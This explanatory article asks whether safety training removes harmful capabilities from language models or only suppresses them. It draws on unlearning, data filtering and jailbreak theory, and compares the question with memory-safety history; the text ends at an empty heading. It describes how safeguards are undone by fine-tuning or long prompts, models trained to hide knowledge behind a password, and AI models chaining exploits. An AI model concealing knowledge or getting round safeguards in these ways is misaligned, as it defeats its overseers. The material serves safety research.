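# Do safety training methods remove classes of misbehavior or only raise the cost of eliciting it?

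## What it means to remove a behavior or to raise its cost

Large language models learn to produce text from enormous collections of writing, and some of what they learn is unwelcome, such as how to help with an attack or write abuse. Developers give them further training, usually called safety training, to keep that material out of their answers. Researchers disagree about whether this training removes the unwanted ability or leaves it in the model and makes it harder to bring out. Software engineers make a similar distinction between defenses that end a whole class of bugs and defenses that make a bug harder to exploit.

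A change to a model removes a capability if nothing left in the model would help someone recover it, so that it must be learned from scratch. If the capability appears less often but is still in the model, the change has suppressed it.

### How a model learns, and where safety training comes in

A language model is a neural network, which consists of simple, connected processing units arranged in layers. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. The weights store what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run and change the model.

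Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes a particular piece of text. They change with every word, unlike the weights, which stay the same from one question to the next. Researchers look at activations to learn what a model is computing, as opposed to what it prints.

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. Developers show the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with guidance from more than 100 experts. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular way of behaving. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, to suit it to a task or change how it responds. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes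 pretraining as giving models capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and later training as drawing them out in a form people can use. If that is right, most safety training happens after the model has acquired the capabilities that the training is meant to deal with.

Developers have four main kinds of method:

- In refusal training, they fine-tune the model to decline harmful requests, often using human ratings of its answers as the guide.
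- Representation-level interventions act on the model's activations instead of only on its output text. One example, circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful material produces activations unrelated to the ones it used to produce.
- Unlearning aims to take chosen data or behaviors out of a trained model without training it again from scratch, in the definition that Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, use. Developers pick a forget set, the material the model should lose, and a retain set, on which it should stay as good as before.
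- Pretraining data filtering takes chosen material out of the training text before the model first learns from it.

These categories overlap. Like unlearning, for instance, circuit breaking uses a forget set and a retain set, and some researchers count it as a form of unlearning.

### Capability and propensity

Suppose a developer wants a model never to state the year the Eiffel Tower opened. One model's pretraining data included the date, 1889, many times, and the developer then fine-tuned the model to reply that it doesn't know. The developer trained a second model on text with every mention of the date removed. When asked for the year, both models give the same reply.

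A model has a capability if it can do something under some input or after some further training, even if it normally doesn't. Its propensity is how likely it is to do that thing in ordinary use. The developer lowered the first model's propensity to give the date but left the capability in place. The second model lacks the capability. Practice at answering questions about other dates might get the first model to give 1889 again, and researchers call any such attempt to get a model to show what it can do elicitation. The same practice could not teach the second model the year unless it could work the year out from the remaining text. A sentence saying that the tower was built for a fair marking the centenary of the French Revolution would be enough, so thorough filtering is hard.

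Researchers have deliberately built models much like the first one. *Seamless Deception* (2026), a study of how models conceal knowledge, adapts an ordinary unlearning method. For each question the model should stop answering, such as "Who is Einstein?", the researchers add a copy that begins with a secret password to the set of questions it should keep answering. Training then rewards the model for showing its knowledge only when the password is present. A tester without the password could easily conclude that the model had forgotten Einstein.

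*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws on an older distinction in cognitive science between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, the way that capacity shows on a given occasion. Its example is a model that cannot answer a test in the required format but assigns a higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong one. A bad score may therefore result as much from the test as from a lack of competence in the model.

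Capabilities and propensities also behave differently as quantities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard formula in educational testing for the probability of success on a task:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success rises, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More capability never hurts. For a propensity such as risk aversion, they multiply two of these curves, one rising at a lower limit l and one falling at an upper limit u, and then rescale the product so that it peaks at 1:

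P ∝ σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Success is now likely only inside a band, so a model can fail by being too reckless or too cautious to act. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the one for capability. Refusal plausibly has this second shape, since a model can be dangerous because it refuses too little or useless because it refuses too much. Developers therefore tune how readily a model refuses, which in itself gives no reason to expect that the model has lost the underlying knowledge.

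The distinction may also determine which methods can work at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtered pretraining, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) noticed that filtering seemed to durably protect against unwanted scientific knowledge but not against toxic language or willingness to comply with harmful requests. They speculate that precise facts come from a small share of the training documents, which a developer can find and remove, while a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge and can emerge despite filtering.

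### Three levels of access

Whether a safeguard holds depends on what the person testing it is able to do to the model.

At the shallowest level, an attacker can only send prompts. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standard test of how well deployed models keep to their safety rules under attack, assumes an adversary who sends a single prompt and reads the reply, but cannot see the weights, the training data or any filters. Actual users can also carry on a conversation and adapt as they go, which the benchmark does not cover.

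Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer supplies examples, and the company trains a version of the model on them and keeps the weights on its own machines. The customer can change the model this way, but the company can still inspect the examples, watch how the customer uses the result and close the account.

None of those checks remain once someone has full control of the weights. Anyone can download and alter the weights of an open-weight model, and a thief who stole a closed model's weights could alter them too. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall weights after release. *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for this setting, counts tampering as successful when a model complies with more unsafe requests while largely keeping its general abilities. It also notes that developers can accidentally weaken safeguards when they adapt a model for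 a harmless purpose.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses slightly different levels of access for outside evaluators. Black-box access means prompts and replies, grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access covers everything, including fine-tuning. The paper's main argument for deeper access is that it reduces false negatives, in which evaluators miss a dangerous capability that the model has.

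A method can appear to remove a behavior under one kind of test and only suppress it under a stronger one. O'Brien and colleagues compared models pretrained on filtered text with models that had received circuit breaking, using harmless biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The two safeguards did about equally well against prompts, so a tester who could only prompt the models would have had little reason to think that one removed the knowledge more thoroughly. When the researchers fine-tuned the models, circuit breaking soon stopped working, even if the new training text had nothing to do with biology. The filtered models resisted training on the biology itself for far longer and gained no biology knowledge from the unrelated text.

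The filtered models had a different weakness. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, these models used it about as well as unfiltered ones did, whereas circuit breaking interfered with such use. That result is consistent with the knowledge having been removed, because the passage supplied it. But a model without the knowledge may still be able to help someone who already has it.

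Output tests alone cannot settle such cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, explains that two models can respond identically while computing their answers in radically different ways. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) defines grades of unlearning that take an adversary's access into account. The weakest grade, behavioral suppression, holds only under standard conditions and against people who can only send prompts. In a middle grade, the internal traces of the knowledge are weaker but still present. True forgetting has to hold against every class of adversary, including those with the model's weights, and that paper calls it an open challenge for large language models.

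### Four positions

Some researchers hold that safety training only suppresses misbehavior. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, wrote that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities it leaves unchanged. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes a related argument about unlearning, that the part of the network that turns internal states into words can stop expressing knowledge those states still contain.

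Others think removal is possible if developers act early enough. Rathi and Radford accept that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it, and conclude that developers should shape what the model learns during pretraining. They used medical knowledge in fairly small models as a proxy because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to test dangerous capabilities directly.

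A third group doubts that removal is the right goal, since making misbehavior hard enough to elicit may be sufficient for safety. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer who cannot argue that an assistant is incapable of serious harm, and instead argues that safeguards keep the expected harm below a set threshold.

The last position is that firm guarantees must come from the system around the model: filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of users, and sandboxing, which restricts what a model can do to the outside world. One argument for it is that mathematical proofs that a model will behave safely do not yet scale to large models, according to Bengio and colleagues. They also report that filters are effective against many harms but still fail against some attacks, and that sandboxing prevents some useful work.

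The first two views agree about training that comes after pretraining but disagree about whether anything better is available. A method that only suppresses a behavior can still be useful. Bengio and colleagues say that unlearning can make models substantially safer, even though nobody has yet made it robust.

The case for raising the cost depends on how that cost grows with further fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues observe that someone who can fine-tune a model a little can usually fine-tune it much more at little extra cost, so a safeguard that multiplies the required training may add less protection than the multiple implies. They think good training data could be the real bottleneck but did not measure that. The case for outside safeguards depends on who runs the system. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) notes that filters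 remain useful in deployment but cannot stop people from altering weights they hold. For open-weight models, then, the fourth position amounts to saying that no firm guarantee is available.

### Kinds of evidence and the questions they can answer

Most of the evidence is better at showing that a capability remains than that it is gone. If testers elicit a capability, the model had it, or at least enough of it to make recovery easy. If they fail, a better attempt might have succeeded, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge about their own tests. Each kind of evidence also addresses a fairly narrow question.

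- The history of software security can show whether defenses that only raised costs held up over time, and what the ones that ended a class of bugs had in common. It gives a pattern to look for and measures nothing about language models.
- Mathematical results can establish what a method could or could not guarantee, provided their assumptions fit real models.
- Tests through prompts measure how much effort it takes to get a forbidden answer out of a model as its developer offers it. They say little about what is left inside.
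- By reading and altering activations, researchers can ask whether knowledge is still present after safety training, and whether the model still uses it.
- Retraining tests, in which researchers fine-tune a safeguarded model, show how much of a lost capability returns and how fast. The telling comparison is with a model that never had the capability. If the safeguarded model gets there sooner, its weights were still helping.
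- Models trained from scratch without the dangerous material provide that comparison. They also show what prevention costs in abilities the developer wanted to keep.
- Planted behaviors let researchers check a method against a known answer, because they trained the misbehavior in themselves and know what should be gone.
- Misbehavior that appears with no attacker present is evidence about propensity. A higher price for elicitation protects nobody when the model produces the behavior unprompted, so here the question is how often it still happens in ordinary use.

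## The record in software security

Engineers have dealt with memory errors, a kind of software flaw, for more than thirty years. For most of that time, they left them in their programs and added defenses that made the errors harder to exploit. Recently, many have switched to programming languages that prevent most memory errors. Web developers made a similar change in how they handle SQL injection, another kind of flaw.

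### A small memory error

A running program keeps its data in memory, a long row of numbered cells. Each cell's number is its address, and a pointer is a stored address. Most operating systems and browsers are written in C and C++, which do not check that a pointer stays within the cells set aside for a value, so the programmer has to ensure this every time.

Suppose a program reserves eight memory cells for a user's name and uses the ninth to store 0 for an ordinary user or any other number for an administrator. It copies in whatever the user types without checking the length. If an ordinary user types a nine-letter name, the last letter replaces the 0 in the ninth cell, and the program then treats that user as an administrator. The user has done this only by entering data, without changing the program's code.

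*SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013), a survey of memory attacks and defenses, distinguishes two kinds of error. In a spatial error, a program uses a pointer to reach outside the memory assigned to it. In a temporal error, it keeps using memory it has already released for reuse. Either kind can let an attacker read or change data that should be out of reach, and a corrupted pointer often leads to further errors.

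Attackers usually want to take control of a program, not just change a setting. When a program calls a function, a reusable piece of code, it stores the address to return to afterwards in a region of memory called the stack, close to the function's own data. An attacker who overwrites that address can choose what the program does next, and most mitigations aim to prevent this kind of takeover.

### Four mitigations and their assumptions

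A stack canary is a secret random number placed between a function's data and its return address. Before the function returns, the program checks the number and stops if it has changed. The designers assumed that an attacker would overwrite memory in one continuous run, and so would have to overwrite the canary without knowing its value. But some errors let an attacker write directly to a chosen address, and others reveal the contents of memory, including the canary. Programs also store code addresses in places other than return addresses, and canaries don't protect those. Canaries became popular anyway because they slow a program by less than 1% and cause no compatibility problems.

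Early attackers often sent machine code disguised as data and then diverted the program into it. Non-executable memory blocks this because the processor will not run anything in a region meant for data, and operating systems also prevent changes to the program's own code. This defense relied on attackers needing to bring their own code, but they learned to string together pieces of code already in the program. Szekeres and colleagues note that large libraries usually contain enough pieces to carry out any computation. Protected systems still do not run injected data, so the defense ruled out one technique, but it did not fix the memory errors.

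Address randomization counters this reuse of code by putting a program's code and data in unpredictable places, so that an attacker does not know where the useful pieces are. It works only while the locations stay secret. Older machines had so few possible positions that attackers could guess them, and on newer machines attackers could use one memory error to read an address and a second to take control. Szekeres and colleagues list six exploits from 2011 and 2012, against Firefox and Internet Explorer among others, that got past both randomization and non-executable memory. *SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations* (Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, 2026) reports that researchers took over a decade to show that randomizing code could not stop code reuse by itself.

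Abadi and colleagues proposed control-flow integrity in 2005. The compiler lists the permitted destinations of each jump in a program, and the running program checks every jump whose destination could vary. This assumes that the lists contain few incorrect destinations and that a program must make a forbidden jump to do harm. But the lists permit more destinations than are correct at any given moment, and researchers built attacks out of whole functions that were still permitted. Other attacks corrupt ordinary data without making a forbidden jump, as in the administrator example.

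In 2013 Szekeres and colleagues found that vendors had not adopted the original control-flow integrity design, which slowed programs by about 15% on average and worked badly with shared libraries. Windows 10, Android and the Chrome browser now all enforce some form of control-flow integrity, according to Erlingsson's *How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software without Memory Safety* (2025).

### Why the defenses were fragile

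Szekeres and colleagues concluded that only complete memory safety, which prevents every spatial and temporal error, stops all memory-corruption exploits. Tools could already add it to existing C programs, but the best of them increased running time by an average of 116%. Defenses that slowed programs by more than roughly 10% rarely gained wide use, so vendors deployed the faster ones. Szekeres and colleagues remark that pundits had repeatedly declared the problem solved, only for new attacks to prove them wrong.

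Jacobs and colleagues explain what went wrong more precisely. They call a defense fragile if it tends to fail when assumptions about the attacker, the setting or the other defenses around it no longer hold. To test for this, they drew a map of memory attacks. Each point is something an attacker can do, such as reading a secret address, and each line is a step from one ability to another. A defense blocks certain lines, and a program then checks whether an attacker who starts with a memory error can still reach a goal, such as running code of their choice.

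The researchers placed 40 representative defenses on this map. They assumed the attacker had the program's source code and as many attempts as needed, so the result does not depend on attackers being unskilled or impatient. Defenses that act early, by preventing or catching invalid pointers, generally worked under their stated assumptions, although few covered every kind of memory error. Rust, a memory-safe programming language, blocked every modeled attack without outside protection. Defenses that let the attacker corrupt memory and then try to contain the consequences often left some way to attack the program.

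Graphics processors, which run most AI workloads, often lack the protections against running data as code and rewriting code that ordinary processors have had for two decades. When Jacobs and colleagues removed those protections from the model, the early defenses were unaffected, but every defense against diverted jumps became fragile, because an attacker who can rewrite the code doesn't need to divert a jump.

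The map covers only known kinds of attack, and it tests designs, so a faulty implementation of a correct design would still pass. It is better evidence about which assumptions a defense depends on than about how often real attacks succeed.

### Ending SQL injection

Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds each query by pasting the user's text into a command such as "find the customer named ...". If that text contains SQL, the database may run it. Attackers used this flaw to copy or alter entire databases.

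With a parameterized query, a program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the user's text separately. The database treats that text as a value whatever it contains, so the program doesn't have to anticipate every trick, as a filter for suspicious input would. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), writes for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches, and a program that still pastes user text into its commands is as vulnerable as ever. Language models have no comparable boundary between instructions and data, so he doubts that anyone will fix prompt injection as thoroughly.

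### Memory-safe languages and the Android figures

The Rust compiler rejects ordinary code unless it can establish that every pointer refers to valid data. When it cannot confirm a condition in advance, such as that a position lies inside an array, it adds a check that stops the program if the condition fails. In the administrator example, this check would stop the program before it wrote the ninth letter into the ninth cell.

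The largest body of evidence comes from Android, Google's phone operating system. Its developers began to favor memory-safe languages for new code around 2019, when memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. In 2024, Google reported that the share had fallen to 24%. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The number of memory errors also dropped, from 223 in 2019 to under 50 in later years (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not fall merely because other flaws multiplied. Google was also making its older code safer over the same period, so the move to memory-safe languages such as Rust may not explain the whole decline.

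Android contains about 5 million lines of Rust, in which developers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. Vander Stoep puts the historical rate for Android's C and C++ at about 1,000 per million. The comparison is rough because it depends on a single bug and people have had less time to search the newer Rust code. But even if developers had missed 99 of every 100 flaws in the Rust code, the true rate would be 20 per million lines, one-fiftieth of the rate for C and C++.

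In 2013 Szekeres and colleagues called it unrealistic to rewrite billions of lines of C and C++ in safer languages. Android's developers mostly avoided doing so. They left the old code in place and concentrated on new code, because that is where most vulnerabilities are. Google models the survival of vulnerabilities as exponential decay. If they last λ years on average, the share remaining after t years is

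e^(−t/λ)

If the average vulnerability lifetime λ is 2.5 years, which is typical of Google's projects, five-year-old code has e² ≈ 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Lifetimes from a wider study of open-source software give a factor of 3.4. Once developers stop adding memory errors, their total number falls quickly even if most of the code is still in C or C++.

Google also found that moving to Rust saved work. Android's Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than comparable C++ changes, and developers had to roll back medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Canaries and control-flow integrity, by contrast, add continuing overhead to every product that uses them.

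### The edges of class removal

Rust does not prevent every memory error. Some code has to handle memory directly, for instance to communicate with hardware, and Rust allows this inside blocks that the programmer marks "unsafe". About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks. Most of the language's checks still apply there, and Vander Stoep reports that unsafe Rust has had far fewer bugs than the same amount of C or C++.

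The one potential vulnerability in Android's Rust code was a buffer overflow in an unsafe part of a program that reads images. It nearly shipped, but the developers caught it before any public release. Even if it had shipped, attackers could not have used it on phones with Android's standard memory allocator, the component that hands out memory. That allocator surrounds large blocks of memory with regions that programs can't access, so the overflow would have crashed the program instead of corrupting other data. Crashes of this kind also helped the developers find the bug. Rust removes a class of bugs, the allocator's exploit mitigation covered an exception, and Google continues to use both.

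Code outside any unsafe block depends on the compiler and on the standard library, the basic functions that come with the language. Both have had flaws. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft researchers found several memory errors in the library, some of which a program could trigger even if its author wrote only safe code. The library uses unsafe code internally, and parts of it relied on other code that did not always behave correctly. A few weeks later the AI company Anthropic published *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), on using language models to search for bugs. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the search found a flaw in the compiler that, for more than seven years, had let safe code read released memory.

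These flaws weaken the claim that safe Rust cannot corrupt memory. They are in code that nearly all Rust programs share, so one fix corrects every program that developers rebuild with the new version, whereas a memory error in an ordinary C program needs its own fix.

The greater exposure is in older code. The decay curve describes averages, and some bugs survive for decades. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Rebert (2026), in *Memory Safety at Scale*, expects parts of operating systems and widely used libraries to stay in C and C++ even after extensive rewriting. He adds that a safe language will not fix every memory problem in browser components that generate machine code as they run.

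AI may speed up the rewriting. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes using it to translate an old C image-reading library into Rust. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the translation ran about as fast as the original but still needed human oversight.

A partial rewrite can also reintroduce an old vulnerability. Jacobs and colleagues modeled a program that was half Rust and half C, with one of the strongest available forms of control-flow integrity protecting the C. Each half was safe from diverted jumps when they tested it alone, but the combined program was not, because the C half could corrupt an address that the Rust half then trusted. The researchers also examined 55 combinations of early defenses that would each fully protect the C half by itself. Only four were still sound next to Rust, and all four prevented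 invalid pointers from arising. The others caught an invalid pointer only when it was used, by which time it might already have passed to the Rust half.

### What mitigations achieved

Mitigations that made attacks harder did protect people. PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far* describes a 2019 talk in which Matt Miller of Microsoft showed that the company was fixing more vulnerabilities every year, while the number that attackers exploited had fallen since a peak in 2010. Worms that spread from one Windows computer to the next had become rare, and criminals relied more on tricking people. The mitigations had reduced the harm from memory errors, but these errors still made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities Microsoft patched.

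Rewriting the foundations of server software will take a decade or more, so Erlingsson argues for adding more mitigations in the meantime. He believes that four of them together could prevent nearly all remote attacks that take full control of existing C and C++ programs. They protect the stack, restrict jumps, divide memory into many separate regions, and make pointers hard to forge. His main evidence comes from Apple, which has deployed such defenses since 2019. Successful attacks on its devices became less common, and the market price of a working attack rose sharply. He accepts that attackers could still alter a program's behavior in lesser ways and that some programs would remain open to takeover.

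Making attacks harder protects only against attackers who lack the resources to carry them out, and AI is changing what resources an attack takes. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026), Anthropic's security researchers described tests of Mythos Preview. On a set of Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed, an earlier model produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers without security training asked it to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. The search that found the old OpenBSD bug took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000.

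Carlini and colleagues distinguish defenses that add friction from those that impose hard barriers. Friction makes an attack tedious, which may not do much to stop a model that can work through thousands of tedious steps. A hard barrier blocks a step however patient the attacker is. The researchers expect friction-based defenses to weaken considerably against attackers with AI, but they still recommend hard barriers, such as non-executable memory and address randomization in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

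Their own results make randomization an awkward example of a hard barrier. They describe attacks on Linux in which Mythos Preview got past it by using a separate flaw to learn the secret locations. In nearly a dozen cases, it combined two, three or four vulnerabilities to take full control of a machine on which it already had an ordinary user's access. Randomization is a hard barrier in the sense that an attacker may need a second bug, however long they work on the first. If a model can easily find more bugs, that requirement only adds to the work of an attack.

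Layered defenses did stop the model from exploiting the Linux kernel over a network. It found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working exploit. It succeeded on FreeBSD, another operating system, partly because the usual mitigations happened not to cover the flawed code.

In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reported that an unreleased model had taken control of Linux remotely, without any action by a user. The April result on Linux had shown only what one model could do with a certain amount of searching, not that remote attacks were impossible.

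### Four marks of class removal

Parameterized queries and memory-safe languages have four features in common:

- **A rule covers every input.** A database never runs a parameter as a command, no matter what characters it contains. Non-executable memory can meet this standard as well, so the feature is not sufficient by itself.
- **The root cause is gone.** SQL injection needs user text that the database might read as a command, and memory corruption needs an invalid pointer. Where the rule holds, these no longer occur. All four mitigations leave the invalid pointer in place and interfere with what an attacker does next.
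- **The exceptions are known.** A reviewer can search a Rust program for the word "unsafe" and examine what turns up. The compiler and the standard library also belong on the list, as the recent bugs confirm. For address randomization, defenders learned many of the exceptions from attackers.
- **The attacker's skill does not matter.** Nobody can write a cleverer piece of text that a correctly parameterized query will run. A better attacker, or a better model, can only look for a mistake in the rule's enforcement or a place where the rule does not apply.

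An engineer can check most of this by reading the design and the code, before anyone attempts an attack. Nobody can yet read a language model's weights that way, so researchers must use mathematical arguments about a safety method, or tests of the trained model, to work out whether the method has any of these features.

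## What theory says can be guaranteed

Researchers have defined mathematically what it would mean to remove a behavior from a language model, and have worked out what follows if a developer only makes it rare. They have also proved some guarantees about systems built around a model that remains vulnerable.

### Removing a fact

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose a strict definition of removal. Their example is the year the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded, 1948. If the WHO had been founded in 1949, and everything written about it reflected that, a model trained on those texts would have slightly different weights. If unlearning has removed the fact, the weights afterwards should give no clue about which of the two worlds the model was trained in. Two models may still differ because training is partly random,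 but the differences must not depend on the founding year.

Call the answer Y, the weights after training θ, and the unlearning process U. The requirement is then

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If 1948 and 1949 start out equally likely, there is one bit of uncertainty about the year, so the mutual information between the weights and the year can be anywhere from 0 to 1 bit. If someone could name the right year 90% of the time by examining the weights after unlearning, the mutual information would be at least 0.53 bits, and the fact would still be in the weights even if the model never gave the date again.

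This definition covers anything that anyone could do with the weights, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that this makes it stricter than safety requires. If the weights held a fact in a code that would take a billion years to break, the fact would count as present even though no attacker could extract it. Nobody can calculate the quantity directly for a large model, because that would mean training many copies in both imaginary worlds, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a retraining test.

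The definition also applies only to facts that a model could not work out from its other knowledge, and it fits skills much less well. A model that has lost the answer to 17 × 24 can still reach 408 by adding 17 × 20 and 17 × 4. The answer also could not have been different, so there is no uncertainty about Y, and the mutual information is zero however well the model multiplies. The definition therefore cannot be used to distinguish a model that has lost the skill from one that has kept it. Deeb and Roger name coding as a capability that their method does not cover. Covering it would require dividing it into pieces that don't help with one another, which is hard.

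*UnUnlearning* (2024) makes a similar distinction between "axioms", which are given facts, and "theorems", which a model can derive from them. A model might forget what a cat is, but a user can describe one in the prompt, and the model will understand if it still knows the simpler ideas in the description. The paper concludes that developers who make a model unlearn something must also keep users from reintroducing it. To remove a dangerous skill that depends on ordinary chemistry or programming, a developer might have to remove the ordinary knowledge too, which few would accept.

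### Small probabilities and long prompts

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, if a developer makes a behavior extremely rare but does not remove it, some prompt will still make it likely.

They treat a model as a blend of two sources of text, one that behaves badly (P₋) and one that behaves well (P₊):

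P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The number α is the weight of the bad source before anyone enters a prompt, and safety training makes it small. A prompt then acts as evidence about which source the text comes from. If the bad source would have been more likely to produce that prompt, the balance shifts toward it:

new odds = old odds × P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt)

As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose the bad source starts at odds of one in a million, and each sentence of context multiplies the odds by ten. Six sentences bring the odds to even. If the developer trains the model further and makes the behavior a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only three more sentences. Another thousandfold reduction adds another three. But in this model, odds that start at exactly zero stay at zero, however much context the attacker adds.

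The theorem has the same form. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) / β

In this formula, β measures how strongly each sentence favors the bad source, and ε is how close the model's behavior has to come to that source's. The rarity of the behavior, α, appears only inside a logarithm, so making the behavior much rarer adds little to the prompt length needed to elicit it.

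Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common precautions. If a developer puts a fixed instruction to behave well before every conversation, the attacker's prompt must grow in proportion to the instruction's length. If the system drafts n answers and releases the best one, the attacker needs only about (log n)/β more sentences. Misbehavior is somewhat harder to elicit in a conversation, because the model's own polite replies count as evidence for the good source, and the attacker has to outweigh them.

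Safety training may also increase β, which helps an attacker. In tests on Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model from Meta, the researchers estimated that β was about five times larger than in the same model before safety training. They conjecture that training makes bad behavior rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to single out with a prompt. In the toy example, if training made the behavior a thousand times rarer but raised the multiplier from ten to a hundred, an attacker would need five sentences, one fewer than before the training.

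### How well the assumptions hold

The theorem applies only if the model contains a source that behaves badly whatever the prompt, and that source remains distinguishable from the good source however long the text becomes. The paper's abstract describes the result too broadly, as applying to any behavior with a finite probability. For example, a program that ignores its prompt and insults the user once in every million replies has a positive probability of producing an insult, but no prompt can raise that probability.

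The weight that would have to be zero is that of a source that behaves badly in a sustained and competent way, not the probability of particular words. A standard language model gives every possible string of words some probability above zero, even if it has never seen anything dangerous, so a developer can't bring the probability of particular words to zero.

Models seem to treat their context as evidence in roughly the way the theorem assumes. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) found that a formula based on updating odds is a good fit for how models adapt to examples in a prompt. In models that had received further training, the formula accurately predicted when suppressed behaviors would return.

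The constant multiplier in the toy example is harder to defend. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) finds that evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence grew with the square root of the number of sentences. The one-in-a-million behavior would take 36 sentences to elicit instead of six, and the one a thousand times rarer would take 81 instead of nine. Extra training would then give much more protection, though still a finite amount. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues allow for evidence that weakens as the prompt gets longer, and the required prompt length then grows faster than a logarithm.

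The researchers' experiment fits the theory reasonably well. They had full access to the weights of Llama 2 13B chat and tested a mild trait, agreeableness. The model's behavior changed after about three sentences, close to the predicted number, and the default safety instruction delayed the change by about one sentence. But nobody knows how to extract the "bad source" from a real model, so the researchers had to use a stand-in. The theorem also covers only the next sentence a model produces, whereas serious misuse might need pages of correct work.

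Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming two sources. They divide each prompt into a concept (the subject of the request) and a query (the wording around it). The attacker may change only the wording. Under their assumptions, some wording will probably get a harmful answer out of a safety-trained model. However, they assume that safety training leaves harmful answers among the model's possible outputs, which they support with earlier experiments that extracted such answers from safety-trained models.

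Both proofs therefore assume that training suppresses misbehavior without removing it, and show that the model remains vulnerable as a result, but neither proves that training can only suppress. Still, anyone who cites a very low rate of misbehavior as evidence of safety needs further evidence, because a model that rarely misbehaves under ordinary prompts can misbehave often under some other prompt.

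Training a model toward zero probability of harmful answers doesn't guarantee reaching it either. Su and colleagues propose a modified training objective whose ideal solution would give certain harmful answers a probability of exactly zero. In tests on a standard collection of attacks, the attacks succeeded 37% of the time on average with their method, compared with 42% with the usual one.

### A limit that holds for every prompt

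A very small probability can be a real guarantee if no prompt can raise it. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) achieves this for chatbots with a narrow subject, such as health advice. The method adds a second, much smaller model trained only on text about the permitted subject. The main model proposes an answer, and the system compares the probability each model assigns to it. If the small model's probability is far lower, the system rejects the answer and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

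The small model never sees the user's prompt, so the prompt cannot influence its judgment of a given answer. For any prompt x and any answer y, the probability that the whole system M gives that answer obeys

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

where N is the length of the answer, T is the number of attempts, k sets how strict the comparison is, and G(y) is the probability that the small model assigns to the answer. The prompt x does not appear on the right-hand side. The main model may be as easy to manipulate as Wolf and colleagues suppose, and the limit still holds.

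The model answers fewer questions correctly under stricter limits. Without the check, the main model scored 73.4% on a medical question test. The score fell to 66.7% when Emde and colleagues capped the chance of each of their off-topic sample answers at one in 100,000 for any prompt, and to 47.7% when they lowered the cap to one in ten billion.

The guarantee also limits each forbidden answer only separately, and there are far too many ways to word a forbidden answer for anyone to add up the limits. The small model handles meaning poorly, too. "Once a year" is a sensible reply about tax returns, so a tax chatbot might also give it to someone who asks how often to shower. A general-purpose assistant has no narrow subject to enforce. For a model that does have one, the researchers say their method can keep it on that subject but probably can't make it behave well within it.

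### Instructions and data

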